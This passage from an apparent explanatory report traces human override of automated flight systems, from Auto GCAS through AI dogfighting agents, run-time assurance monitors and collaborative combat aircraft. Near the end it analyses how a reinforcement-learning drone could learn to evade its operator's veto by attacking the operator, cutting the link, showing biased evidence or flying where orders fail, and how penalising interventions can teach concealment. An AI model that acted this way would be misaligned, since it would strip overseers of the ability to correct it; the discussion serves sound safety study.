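An aircraft that pulls up harder can start its recovery later. In the table, a 2 g recovery uses 640 metres more height than a 5 g one, so it has to begin about five seconds earlier, when the pilot may still have the dive fully under control. This is a problem for light aircraft, whose certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g. LeClair's team still reported few needless activations when they flew a light-aircraft version 53 times, but they also found critical deficiencies in the software. They think a system that can choose among several escape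 routes, for instance by turning away as well as climbing, may need much less g than engineers had assumed.

### What pilots made of it

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about why they trusted or distrusted Auto GCAS. The most important factor was that Auto GCAS avoided false alarms. The pilots had also seen it work reliably in tests, and it recovered the way they had been trained to, with a wings-level 5 g pull.

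Pilots liked being able to see when the system was about to activate. Two arrowheads on the head-up display, the transparent screen in front of the pilot, move toward each other as the aircraft gets closer to needing a recovery. Army helicopter crews had responded similarly in 1998 to small buttons that showed what their cockpit associate had inferred.

These findings do more to explain the pilots' trust than to measure it, because the interviews produced no figures on how often needless pull-ups occurred or how many pilots turned the system off. Test pilots also know far more about the software than most squadron pilots do. Thuloweit's *416th FLTS testers meet with Auto GCAS survivor* reports that Major Luke O'Sullivan, an F-16 instructor, admitted after meeting the developers that he hadn't really thought about the code and testing behind the system.

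Too much trust could also do harm. Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might fly lower and harder, believing the system would always save them, and might even use the arrowheads as a guide to how low they could go. The designers had assumed that pilots would fly exactly as before. If pilots take more risks instead, some of the safety gain disappears, but a count of saves wouldn't reveal that loss and might even rise.

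### How a pilot overrides it

The simplest way for a pilot to override the system is to pull up before it does. If the pilot starts a recovery in time, the predicted path stays clear of the ground and the system never engages. This resembles management by exception, with a deadline that depends on the terrain.

The Navy's version for older F/A-18 Hornets first gives visual and audible warnings and takes over only if the pilot doesn't respond, according to NAVAIR's *Test squadrons prove ATAWS ready for legacy Hornet pilots* (2025). The software can roll the aircraft and pull up, but it can't add power because these Hornets have manual throttles. Two squadrons flew 64 test flights, including 16 to check for needless activations over desert and mountains, and found only minor anomalies.

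A pilot can also switch Auto GCAS off, and O'Sullivan's squadron routinely checks that it is on before take-off. Defence Blog confirms that the pilot can still override a recovery once it has begun. Pilots insisted on having this final authority, according to the Dutch aerospace centre NLR. LeClair's team also wanted an immediate manual disconnect in light aircraft, because a rare faulty activation could itself endanger the aircraft.

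The pilot's ability to override an automatic recovery does no harm when the pilot is unconscious. But a disoriented pilot may feel a correct roll to upright as a roll the wrong way, and fight it. Designers can't remove that risk without also removing the pilot's protection against a faulty activation. They did add a control that starts a recovery on demand. A pilot who realises that something is wrong, but can't tell which way is up, can use it without waiting for the system to act at the last moment.

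### When the data are poor

Auto GCAS depends on accurate data about the aircraft's position and the height of the ground. If the navigation system is off by 100 metres horizontally over a 30-degree slope, the software will place the ground about 58 metres too high or too low. An aircraft descending at 125 metres per second covers that height in about half a second, which is a large part of the time the designers had to work with.

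The engineers therefore had the software include an estimate of the uncertainty in both the predicted path and the terrain. In flight tests, they measured how much the navigation system, the map and the autopilot's imprecision each added to the total error. A larger safety margin would cover more of this error but also make the system act earlier and annoy pilots more often.

The software checks the integrity of its data before it decides that a recovery is needed, and again before it flies one. Skoog's briefing doesn't give the thresholds, but the rule against doing harm implies that the system should not intervene when the data are bad enough. A pilot whose navigation has failed in cloud may then have no automatic protection when disorientation is most likely. However, a violent manoeuvre based on a wrong position could fly a safe aircraft into a mountain.

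The F-22 has a cruder version that depends less on the map. The pilot sets a minimum altitude, which the software treats as a floor. This works well over the sea, but over mountains it presumably protects the aircraft only if the pilot has set the floor above the peaks.

### Aircraft and pilots saved

In May 2016, a foreign student pilot blacked out while following O'Sullivan through a hard turn during training in the south-western United States. He woke to hear his instructor calling "recover", saw the ground coming up and pulled back on the stick, but the F-16 had already begun to roll itself upright.

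Two F-16 pilots passed out over the Nevada training range in 2020. One lost consciousness at about 4,800 metres in January, and the automatic ground collision avoidance system took over about 800 metres above the ground. The other passed out at about 5,200 metres in July, and the system took over at about 1,200. Both pilots woke during the pull-up and helped with it. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science, for its article *Two fighter pilots passed out over Nevada last year*, that the pilots' own actions would have come too late.

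The latest dated official count is from 2022, when the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, an undated page from the laboratory that helped develop the system, lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014. The manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, put the total at 12 F-16s and at least 13 pilots when it announced a contract to equip Israeli F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*.

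The counts also differ because people disagree about what a save is. The Safety Center accepts all three F-22 cases, while Lockheed Martin accepts only one, from Alaska in June 2020. A disoriented pilot had rolled the jet to 135 degrees, almost upside down, and was accelerating towards the ground in cloud when the software pulled it out. In a 2016 case, the software only sounded an alert, and the pilot recovered manually. The Safety Center argued that the pilot hadn't realised how low the jet was and, without the alert, would probably have hit the water or gone below the permitted height. That may be right, but it is mainly evidence for a good warning rather than for software taking control.

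The blackout cases are much stronger evidence, because an unconscious pilot cannot correct the aircraft's course and would almost certainly have crashed without the software. Even by the lowest of these counts, Auto GCAS has clearly saved lives by overriding pilots.

### Crashes without it

The best-documented failures are crashes of aircraft without the system. In 2001, Major Aaron George and the photographer Judson Brohmer died when their jet flew into the ground. The commander of George's old test squadron later said that Auto GCAS could have saved them. By 2009, Skoog had counted seven preventable crashes and five deaths since the start of the project that eventually put the system into service.

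The delay lasted longer in the Navy and Marine Corps, which lost several F/A-18s between 2010 and 2016. In October 2024, an EA-18G Growler, an electronic-warfare version of the F/A-18, hit terrain near Mount Rainier, killing both crew members. It had terrain warnings but no automatic recovery. Aviation Week's *Boeing F/A-18 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Makes Strides* (2025) reports that the Navy has acknowledged Auto GCAS could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 crashes over two decades. In September 2026, the Navy was preparing to install the system on Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

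Far less is public about equipped aircraft that crashed because the pilot had switched off or overridden the system, or because it lacked valid data. A pilot from the Thunderbirds, the Air Force's display team, died in training in 2018 after blacking out, but Popular Science doesn't say whether Auto GCAS was on. None of the published counts of saves comes with a count of equipped jets that still hit the ground. AFRL's claim that the system can prevent 98% of these F-16 crashes matches the design target, which the engineers derived from past accidents. The success rate in service could be lower, and it can't be calculated from saves alone.

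## AI pilots with a human aboard, 2015 to 2026

Auto GCAS controls an F-16 for only a few seconds at a time. In 2015, engineers began testing software that flew a modified F-16 for much longer, while a pilot aboard watched and could take over. Having the pilot there let them fly software that nobody yet knew how to certify.

### Have Raider, 2015 and 2017

The modified F-16 was VISTA, a two-seat test aircraft that can imitate the handling of other aircraft. The Air Force later renamed it the X-62A. In the Have Raider tests, it acted as an automated wingman with a safety pilot aboard. In 2015 it flew in formation with an ordinary F-16, left to carry out a ground attack and then rejoined its leader, according to Lockheed Martin (2017), whose Skunk Works division led the work.

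According to Grams Luftfartsblogg's *Lockheed’s Skunk Works Demos Autonomy For Unmanned Loyal Wingman* (2017), the lead pilot could control VISTA directly through a panel in the lead F-16's cockpit, or select a preplanned mission. The team also programmed VISTA to recognise a "wing flash", a signal pilots use under radio silence, in which the lead rolls 90 degrees and back. Depending on the phase of the mission, VISTA might respond by moving into a closer formation. If a wingman's own sensors can detect the roll, jamming the radio doesn't block the order. But the two jets have to be close together, and a lead who rolls hard to dodge a missile could give an order by accident.

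In March 2017, Have Raider II moved mission planning onto the aircraft. The software planned a ground attack, ranking tasks by the operator's priorities, and replanned when a new ground threat appeared. The team also tested how the software responded to the loss of a type of weapon or to the loss of communications at a critical moment. The planner ran on a separate processor that communicated with the flight control computer through a gateway, an early version of the split between mission autonomy and flight autonomy.

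Students at the Air Force Test Pilot School ran these flights as their final project, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *No Pilot, No Problem*. The lead aircraft was a real one in 2015 but a virtual one on the ground in 2017, so the team tested the harder decisions without a lead pilot who was also busy flying a fighter. Lockheed Martin reported that the demonstrations succeeded but did not say how many replans were good or bad, or how often the safety pilot stepped in.

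### How reinforcement learning trains a pilot

DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme (ACE) turned to software that learns to fly by trial and error. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to collect more reward over time. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing an action in each situation.

DARPA began with the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which eight teams entered software for one-on-one dogfights between simulated F-16s. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2021) describes Lockheed Martin's entry. The software received the state of both aircraft and set the ailerons, elevator, rudder and throttle 50 times a second.

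The simulation calculated gun damage from range and aim, without modelling bullets. An aircraft did damage whenever its opponent was between about 150 and 900 metres away and inside a cone two degrees wide in front of its nose. The damage rate fell steadily from 1 unit per second at the shortest range to zero at the longest. An aircraft also lost if it flew below 1,000 feet (about 300 metres).

A program that starts out flying at random rarely points at its opponent from the right distance, so it gets almost no reward and has little to learn from. The developers therefore added rewards for intermediate steps, a technique called reward shaping, and trained three policies this way, each with different tactics. The "control zone" policy learned to get behind the opponent and stay there. Two "shooter" policies learned to point at the opponent from any direction, one favouring close, damaging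 shots and the other holding a safer firing position.

The reward for position, before any points for shots, shows how the habits arose:

| Situation | Control zone policy | Shooter policies |
|---|---|---|
| Behind the opponent and pointing at it | +1 | 0 |
| Nose to nose with the opponent | −1 | 0 |
| Opponent behind and pointing at the aircraft | −1 | −1 |

The control zone policy rates a nose-to-nose position as badly as having an enemy on its tail. The shooters lose no points for being nose-to-nose, but they do lose points if the opponent also gets them in its sights. In the final matches, the software took aggressive shots from head-on and from the side.

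A fourth policy, the selector, chose ten times a second which of the three should fly. Each flying policy took up to a month to train, and the selector took up to a week. The software first fought easy scripted opponents. Once it won more than half of these fights, it also fought earlier versions of itself and programs that imitated rival teams, and it faced the difficult opponents more often.

A discount factor of 0.99 per step made later rewards count for less. At 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counted for 0.99<sup>50</sup>, or about 61%, of an immediate one, and a reward five seconds away counted for about 8%. The selector made fewer decisions per second, so a reward five seconds away still counted for about 61%. That may be far enough ahead for a dogfight, but if a wingman were trained this way, a reward for saving enough fuel to fly home would count for almost nothing.

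### The 5–0 results of 2020

Heron Systems, a small American company, won the tournament in August 2020, and its software beat an Air Force F-16 pilot 5–0. Lockheed Martin's entry came second, and Pope and colleagues report that it also beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5–0.

The simulator gave the software large advantages. The software received the opponent's exact position, speed, attitude and remaining health, with no sensor errors. In a real fight, an opponent can disappear behind the pilot's own wing or into cloud, and no sensor can measure how badly the opponent's aircraft is damaged. Acceleration also had no physical effect on the software, and a collision in a head-on pass posed no danger to it. The results show that the software could outfly an expert when it had perfect information, but not how well it would find an enemy or cope with a false position.

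Moving the software to another computer changed its behaviour. The developers found that the same network, given the same inputs, produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million on different graphics processors. The network made 50 decisions a second, so these differences could grow over a fight and turn a win into a loss. The developers fixed this by training the networks with fewer decimal places.

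Penalising a mistake in training makes learned software less likely to repeat it but can't rule it out, and in a real jet one mistake could cause a crash. The altitude limit shows this weakness. To teach the software to stay clear of the 1,000-foot floor, its training deducted points for flying low, starting at about 1,400 feet and reaching nearly the full penalty by 1,200 feet. The version entered in competition never broke the floor in 300 test fights, but an early version, trained with a similar penalty, broke it five times in 100 fights against one opponent.

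### The X-62A campaign

From December 2022 to September 2023, the ACE team made 21 test flights with learned policies in the X-62A. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that period. Engineers retrained the AI daily and updated the flight control laws overnight, according to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*. They could also load new software while the jet waited to take off and switch between versions of an agent in the air.

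In September 2023, the X-62A fought the first dogfights between an AI-controlled jet and one flown by a human, an F-16. The team started with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to attacks in which the aircraft approached nose to nose. The jets came within 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Two pilots sat in the X-62A for safety.

Officials said the software performed well but would not say how often it won, citing "national security reasons", according to Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight*. Without a win rate, outsiders can't tell how much of the advantage seen in 2020 carried over to a real aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE, said that gaps remained between simulated and real tests, and Colonel James Valpiani, who ran the Test Pilot School, said that the agents had sometimes behaved in ways the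 team didn't expect.

In May 2024, the X-62A carried Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour while it pursued a crewed jet (Copp, 2024, *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*). The ride is good evidence that the Air Force trusted its safety arrangements, but much weaker evidence about the software's skill.

### Run-time assurance and the safety pilot

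A safety pilot could not have prevented every collision in the dogfights. Two aircraft 600 metres apart and closing head-on at 1,200 miles per hour meet in 1.1 seconds. If the pilot takes 0.7 seconds to see the danger, decide and take over, a 5 g manoeuvre in the remaining 0.4 seconds moves the jet about four metres, less than half an F-16's wingspan. The pilot would have to stop the software before the danger was obvious, and would interrupt many passes that would have been safe.

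Run-time assurance handles such cases automatically. The learned policy proposes a command, and a simpler program, the monitor, predicts the aircraft's path if it briefly followed that command and then began a standard escape manoeuvre. If the predicted path stays within the limits, the command goes through. Otherwise, the monitor blocks it and a tested backup program flies the escape. The backup can then return control to the learned policy or leave it switched off until a human decides.

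In the 30-degree dive used to illustrate Auto GCAS, a 5 g pull-up took about 210 metres of height, and half a second of delay would take about 60 more. If the permitted floor is 1,500 metres, the monitor has to act at about 1,770 metres, whatever caused the learned policy to dive. A monitor can use the same method for other limits, such as the distance to another aircraft or the edge of the test range.

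This division lets engineers test the monitor thoroughly and leave it unchanged while the learned policy changes from day to day. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory, the X-62A's "safety trip" system let its team update an agent and fly it again within hours without raising new airworthiness or safety problems. The software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so safe flights by one version were limited evidence that the next would be safe, which made it more important to have a protective layer that didn't depend on the version.

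There was also no accepted way to certify an aircraft controlled by machine learning, as Valpiani noted in Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet*. Machine learning's reasoning can be opaque, so engineers can't easily prove in advance what such software will do. With run-time assurance, they need to prove only how the monitor and the backup will behave.

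Like Auto GCAS, the monitor can interrupt useful manoeuvres and depends on accurate position data. It also checks only the rules written into it, so it will not catch a wingman that attacks the wrong aircraft while staying within every limit on height, speed and distance. A safety pilot can catch some of those errors, because a person can notice that something is wrong without having a rule for it.

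In April 2026, the HAVE HOLIDAYS programme tested enhanced safety rules that stop the X-62A's software from breaking operating limits set by the user, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

### An unused safety switch

Kohler reports that the pilots aboard the X-62A could disengage the AI independently, and that they never had to use the safety switch during the dogfights. DARPA said that the AI broke none of the training rules that protect pilots in practice combat. This is evidence that the AI flew safely, because the dogfights were close and fast, and the test pilots judging them had their own lives at stake.

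But it covers only the dogfights, not all 21 flights. The number of fights also matters. If there were 30 and the pilots never disconnected the software, the true rate of necessary disconnections could still be nearly one in ten, at the usual 95% confidence level. That would be far too high for routine flying. Changes to the software between fights would weaken the inference further.

The secrecy about wins matters because software that fights cautiously is easier to keep safe. A jet that turns away early and never presses an attack might lose every fight without giving its pilots any reason to use the switch. Valpiani defined trust in the programme as achieving the fight's objectives while complying with the norms for safe and ethical flying. The public knows whether the software complied but has only a general assurance about the objectives.

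If pilots do not use the switch, researchers also have no data on whether overriding the software improves results. They would need cases in which pilots disconnected the software, and a good estimate of what would have happened otherwise. A flight recorder could record the disconnections, and engineers could make the estimate by continuing the manoeuvre in a simulator.

### Measuring trust in jet trainers

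DARPA tried to measure pilots' trust more directly in the L-29, a two-seat jet trainer that the University of Iowa's Operator Performance Laboratory had fitted with sensors. In early flights, announced in 2021, a safety pilot in the front seat flew the jet by hand, following the AI's cues, so that it seemed to be flying itself to the pilot in the back. The pilot in the back managed a simulated battle on a display while instruments recorded physiological responses and where the pilot was looking.

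A pilot who keeps glancing outside to check a manoeuvre presumably trusts the software less than one who concentrates on the battle. Unlike the ratings in the Delft helicopter experiment, this measure doesn't depend on pilots' opinions. But a pilot is right to look away from the display if the software is about to do something dangerous, and a relaxed pilot may be trusting it too much. Researchers therefore have to compare pilots' attention with how well the software is flying.

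Takeovers are easier to interpret if researchers record whether each one was necessary. In the earlier formula, a takeover that prevents a mistake counts towards *h*, and one that interrupts a sound manoeuvre counts towards *f*. DARPA's 2021 announcement explained the method but gave no takeover rates, so it provides neither value. Pilots might also take over from a real AI more often than they did in this setup, because they knew another pilot was in the front seat.

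### A battle manager in another aircraft

Skunk Works later used the Iowa jets to test how a person could direct AI-controlled aircraft from outside. In 2023, two L-29s located and jammed a target, with a scripted virtual fighter acting as battle manager. According to Aerospace Testing International, the 2024 tests moved to air combat. One L-29 first fought a virtual opponent, and then two L-29s fought as a team. In the last test, a human battle manager in the back seat of an L-39 jet used a touchscreen to assign targets to the two L-29s.

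The orders were phrased like "Hawk One engage adversary number two". The AI then flew the aircraft, operated the radar and fired virtual missiles. Such an order overrides the AI by changing its task. Gabe Beard, who managed the work, said "we are currently crawling" in how humans send commands to the AI. The team had deliberately limited the battle manager to single commands.

The L-29s were real, but the enemies, radar and weapons existed only in software. The developers fed the AI unreliable sensor data and gave it no advance knowledge of the enemy's strategy, which made the test fairer than AlphaDogfight, where the AI had perfect information. Beard said simulated and real performance matched more closely as the series went on, but gave no figures.

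The battle manager had a much easier job than a flight lead in a single-seat fighter, because someone else was flying the L-39. The War Zone's *Skunk Works Tests See AI-Enabled L-29 Jets Fly Mock Air-To-Air Mission* quotes John Clark, the head of Skunk Works, as saying a touchscreen may be the fastest way to begin experimenting but may not be the final answer. Neither account includes how long an order took or how often the battle manager had to correct one, so it is unclear from the tests how many aircraft one person could manage.

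### From simulated threats to real sensors

In May and June 2025, the Swedish manufacturer Saab flew Centaur, an AI agent from the German company Helsing, on a Gripen E fighter. Centaur manoeuvred the jet through simulated long-range combat and cued the pilot when to fire. The pilot aboard could take back control and decided whether to shoot, an example of management by consent. In the third flight, the opponent was a real Gripen D rather than a simulated one. Neither jet fired a missile, so the result still depended on models of how the weapons would perform.

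Later that year, Test Pilot School students and Skunk Works studied missile evasion in a project called Have Remy. Aerospace America reports that Lockheed Martin developed dozens of agents and trained them in simple simulations with randomly varied conditions. An agent that has learned to fly many slightly different simulated jets should treat the real one as another variation. The best agents moved on to more realistic simulators, and at least five flew the X-62A in about six flights that autumn.

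A crew took off manually, chose an AI agent and a scenario on a tablet, and pressed "go". The agent then tried to evade a simulated missile. The crew took over once the agent had dodged the missile, been hit or exceeded the safety limits. Because these stopping points were fixed, the flights are useful for testing the software but not for learning when a pilot would choose to override it.

The agents mostly made moves that a fighter pilot would recognise, such as rolling upside down and pulling. But on one flight, an agent banked right and pushed the nose down to turn left, and the crew floated in their seats through a wide outside turn. A flight lead who saw a wingman do this could easily mistake it for a fault. Overriding the aircraft in the middle of an escape might get it shot down, but ignoring a real fault might let it crash.

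The participants set out to test whether the agents could move from simulation to flight, and they said the agents had done so successfully. They weren't measuring how often the agents escaped, and in some scenarios escape was impossible. The flights also couldn't show whether a real missile would have behaved like the simulated one. That may be the larger limitation, since an agent can learn to exploit a weakness that only the simulated missile has.

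The X-62A's next tests used a real sensor instead of simulated target data. In April 2026, in the HAVE HEAT programme, the jet carried an infrared sensor that tracked a T-38 trainer by its heat. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that the AI used the sensor's data to fly 27 intercepts in eight flights. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) notes that the Air Force revealed the tests only in August.

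This closed one of the most important gaps since AlphaDogfight, because the AI had to get into position using infrared sensor data instead of the opponent's exact coordinates. An infrared sensor passively measures the direction of a heat source but not its distance, and New Atlas' *X-62A completes first fully autonomous air intercepts via live sensors* describes real sensor data as often ambiguous, incomplete and noisy. However, the 27 completed intercepts don't give a success rate without the number of attempts, and a T-38 flying as a test target is easier to follow than an enemy trying to hide its heat or draw the sensor towards a decoy.

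### VENOM and AIR

The X-62A is one of a kind, so the Air Force modified several ordinary F-16s in a programme called VENOM. King explains in *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations* that engineers added an automatic throttle so that the software could control thrust as well as the control surfaces. They had been running the software in simulated fights since 2024, first one against one and then two against two. A simulator can repeat the same scenario 1,000 times, which lets engineers find decisions that the software makes too rarely to catch in flight tests.

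Before the flights, the engineers planned to use an F-16 simulator to confirm that no software command could exceed the limits of the aircraft or its pilot. These limits are necessary with a human aboard, but they prevent VENOM from testing the harsher manoeuvres that an uncrewed jet might be able to make.

The modified F-16s began flying in June 2026, initially to check that the equipment worked safely, and in July an AI agent controlled one in the air, according to DVIDS's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* (2026). The pilot can use a switch to change between human and AI control. The kit connects to the flight controls and sensors without changing the jet's core software (DARPA, 2026), which should make it easier to tell faults in the AI from faults in the aircraft.

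DARPA plans to use the VENOM aircraft in Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements (AIR), a programme on combat beyond visual range with several aircraft on each side. Such combat is closer to the work of an automated wingman than dogfighting is. The aircraft have to share information and act on uncertain sensor data over long distances. The programme is meant to prepare for human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed jets. Valpiani, who moved from the Test Pilot School to manage AIR, said many hard questions remain about how combat AI will perform in the confusion of war.

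The first VENOM flights showed that an agent could control a standard F-16, but DARPA and the Air Force reported no comparison between the agent's behaviour in simulation and in flight. That comparison may be harder for long-range combat. Engineers can accurately measure the aircraft's own motion, which matters most in a dogfight, but they have fewer chances to run real tests of the sensors, jamming and missiles that matter more at long range.

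### The drone that attacked its operator

In 2023, a story spread that an Air Force drone had killed its operator in a simulation. Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, had appeared to describe such a test at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in Britain. The drone's task was to destroy missile sites, but a human gave the final instruction. As PolitiFact recounts, the drone in his story had learned that destroying sites was preferred, so it attacked the operator who kept forbidding strikes. After it was trained not to attack the operator, it destroyed the communication tower the operator used.

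No such simulation took place. In June 2023 the society added a correction saying that Hamilton "mis-spoke" and had been describing a hypothetical thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said the Air Force had never run the experiment, according to Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators*. The story is not evidence of how any drone behaved, but it illustrates a real problem in reward design, which engineers can study with simple arithmetic.

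Suppose a simulated drone scores 10 points for each missile site it destroys, and its operator vetoes 40% of attacks. The drone fires unless it receives a veto, and the time it takes to cut the link lowers its score by 1 point. It averages 6 points per site if it leaves the link alone and 10 − 1 = 9 if it cuts the link. Reinforcement learning would tend to favour cutting the link if the drone's actions allowed it. The drone would gain more from doing so if the operator vetoed more attacks.

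| Reward | Average if it leaves the link alone | Average if it cuts the link |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points for any site destroyed | 6 | 9 |
| The same, with a 50-point penalty for attacking the operator | 6 | 9, by attacking the tower |
| 10 points only for a site the operator has approved | 6 | −1 |
| 10 points for any site destroyed or any veto obeyed | 10 | 9 |

The penalty in the second row blocks one way of escaping the veto, but the drone still has a reason to escape it. The third row removes that reason, because an attack without approval earns nothing. However, the drone can still earn more by raising the approval rate, for example by showing the operator only the evidence in favour of an attack. In the fourth row, the drone loses nothing when the operator says no. But it also earns 10 points for proposing a fishing boat as a target and accepting the veto, so it has little reason to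 look for real missile sites.

### Training software to accept an override

The arithmetic applies only to actions the software can take and consequences that occur in training. AlphaDogfight's agents controlled a stick, rudder and throttle in a simulator with no operator, so they could not have learned to attack one. A policy also can't learn to resist a cockpit switch if the switch never appears in its training. Engineers can prevent such learning by putting the switch outside the software's control and by checking what recordings of disconnections would teach before training on them.

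If overrides do occur in training, the learning method matters. Gorton, Strand and Brathen (2024), in *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning*, give the update rule for Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value *Q* of taking action *a* in situation *s*:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The reward is *r*, the next situation is *s*′, the step size is *α* and the discount factor is *γ*. The term with "max" is the value of the best action available next, whether or not the aircraft takes it. If a human takes over at that point and flies home, the override doesn't lower the estimate for the earlier action, because that estimate is still based on the best action the software could have taken next. A method that uses the action actually taken would lower the estimates for whatever came before the override, and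 might teach the software to avoid situations in which humans intervene.

Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong made this argument precise in 2016, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible under certain conditions, and showed how to adapt another common method that is not. This protection is easy to lose in practice. If the training program treats a disconnection as the end of the mission, the software receives no later reward and learns that being disconnected lowers its total. Some methods also add up the rewards from several real steps before estimating the rest, so part of the reward lost to a disconnection still affects what the software learns.

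Engineers want the software to learn from the mistakes that lead to an override. They can penalise the mistake itself, as AlphaDogfight's developers did by deducting points for low flying whether or not anybody was watching. If they instead deduct points whenever the safety pilot intervenes, the software can improve its score either by flying more safely or by making its dangerous flying harder to notice.

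The problem is more realistic with an automated wingman than in the story of the communication tower. A wingman's route affects the strength of its radio link, so software that loses reward whenever the flight lead calls off an attack could learn to fly behind hills, where fewer orders get through. The software could learn this without any concept of a human or of disobedience, and the lead would probably blame the terrain. Engineers could check for this by running the same simulated missions with frequent vetoes and with none. If the wingman loses its link more often when the lead uses the veto, the training has penalized override.

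## Collaborative combat aircraft in the United States, 2021 to 2026

The X-62A and the VENOM fighters carry a pilot who can switch the software off. A collaborative combat aircraft has nobody aboard, so a flight lead or an operator on the ground has to correct it by radio. By 2021, the Air Force Research Laboratory was flying uncrewed jets this way in a programme called Skyborg. Skyborg was a set of software that engineers could move from one aircraft to another.

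It flew that year on two jets, Kratos's Mako and General Atomics' Avenger. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, both stayed inside their assigned airspace, followed navigation commands, manoeuvred in coordination and respected the limits of their airframes. These are basic flying skills, and none of them required the software to judge a threat or ask permission to fire. The flights therefore provide a lot of evidence about whether a human can direct such a jet, but very little about what happens when the human and the software disagree.

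General Atomics and Anduril won contracts in 2024 for the first batch of CCAs, and their prototypes began flying in August and October 2025, as DefenseScoop reports. In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both designs into production. It bought the mission software under separate contracts, an approach it calls "software sold separately" in *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts*. It still aims to have 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

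The aircraft will at first have a narrow job, which FlightGlobal describes as firing air-to-air weapons, taking tasks from human pilots and sending them sensor data. But the software will keep changing after squadrons receive it. Colonel Timothy Helfrich said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Anduril CCA Switches AI Pilots Midflight* that "what you get on day one, that's just the first step".

### Mission software that can change aircraft

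The Air Force can buy aircraft and software separately because of the Autonomy Government Reference Architecture (A-GRA), its standard for connecting mission autonomy to flight autonomy. A consortium that includes the Air Force wrote common interfaces, reference code and a development kit, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Air Force Validates Software Architecture for Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*. Software companies use the kit to build behaviours, and the aircraft's manufacturer joins the finished mission software to its own flight software.

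In a simplified example, the mission software calculates a heading of 40 degrees and an altitude of 9,000 metres, and sends those numbers to the aircraft's flight autonomy in a standard format. The YFQ-42A and YFQ-44A have different shapes, so each one's flight autonomy has to move the control surfaces differently to reach that heading and altitude. Both then send back position, speed and fuel in the same format. Without a standard, the software company would have to rewrite this exchange for every airframe.

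The Air Force first tested Collins Aerospace's Sidekick software on the YFQ-42A and Shield AI's Hivemind on the YFQ-44A. According to Open Arsenal, five companies were competing to supply the mission software in early 2026, but only Collins and Shield AI had been publicly identified.

Aerospace America reports that during the YFQ-44A's flight with Hivemind in February 2026, flight autonomy took the jet to the test area before control passed to Hivemind, which carried out a series of test tasks. (The magazine places the flight at Eglin in Florida, but Shield AI (2026) places it over the Mojave Desert.) The aircraft can evidently fly with no mission software in charge. If Hivemind went wrong, a human could in principle disconnect it and leave the flight autonomy to hold a safe course, provided the designers gave someone a command to do so.

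Separating the layers lets engineers update tactics often without endangering the aircraft's basic safety, but it doesn't keep the aircraft's behaviour consistent. A-GRA standardises the messages, not how programs act on them, so Sidekick and Hivemind could accept the same order to defend an area and carry it out quite differently. A flight lead who has learned how one program flies may then misjudge whether the other's manoeuvre is normal or a fault.

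According to Open Arsenal, one benefit of A-GRA is that the Air Force can send new tactics to the entire uncrewed fleet simultaneously. A flaw in such an update would also reach every wingman at once, so the lead couldn't replace a faulty wingman with a sound one, which is normally the easiest remedy when a single aircraft malfunctions.

Northrop Grumman has used the same approach with its YFQ-48A Talon, the third CCA prototype to receive an Air Force designation. A related test aircraft flew a patrol and simulated engagements using Hivemind software, then switched back to Northrop's Prism.

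The Navy is writing its own version of the standard and has divided the work further. NAVAIR reports that in the demonstration with two BQM-177A target drones, Shield AI supplied the mission autonomy and CTSI supplied the mission planning and the pilot's interface. An order passes from one company's program to the other's before the aircraft acts on it. If the two programs treat the edge of a patrol area differently, the wingman can fly somewhere the lead didn't intend even though each program passed its own tests.

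### One command from cockpit to wingman

Suppose an F-22 pilot tells a YFQ-44A to patrol a line 60 kilometres ahead and report any aircraft that crosses it. The table shows how that order would pass through the system, based on what companies and the Air Force have disclosed and on what any such design must do.

| Step | What happens | What the pilot can do | What is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
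| Pilot's display | The pilot selects the wingman, the task and the line | Change or cancel the order before sending it | Whether the display previews the wingman's route |
| Data link | Radios on the two aircraft exchange the order and an acknowledgement | Resend the order, or give the task to another aircraft | Range, delay and resistance to jamming |
| Mission autonomy | The software checks fuel and limits, then plans the patrol | Adjust or refuse the plan, if the wingman sends it back first | Which actions need consent and which only allow a veto |
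| Flight autonomy | The software turns the plan into movements of the controls | Very little, except by sending a new order or a recall | Whether the pilot can cut out the mission software directly |
| Report back | The wingman sends its position, condition and radar contacts | Compare the report with the order and correct the difference | How often it reports, and whether it gives reasons |

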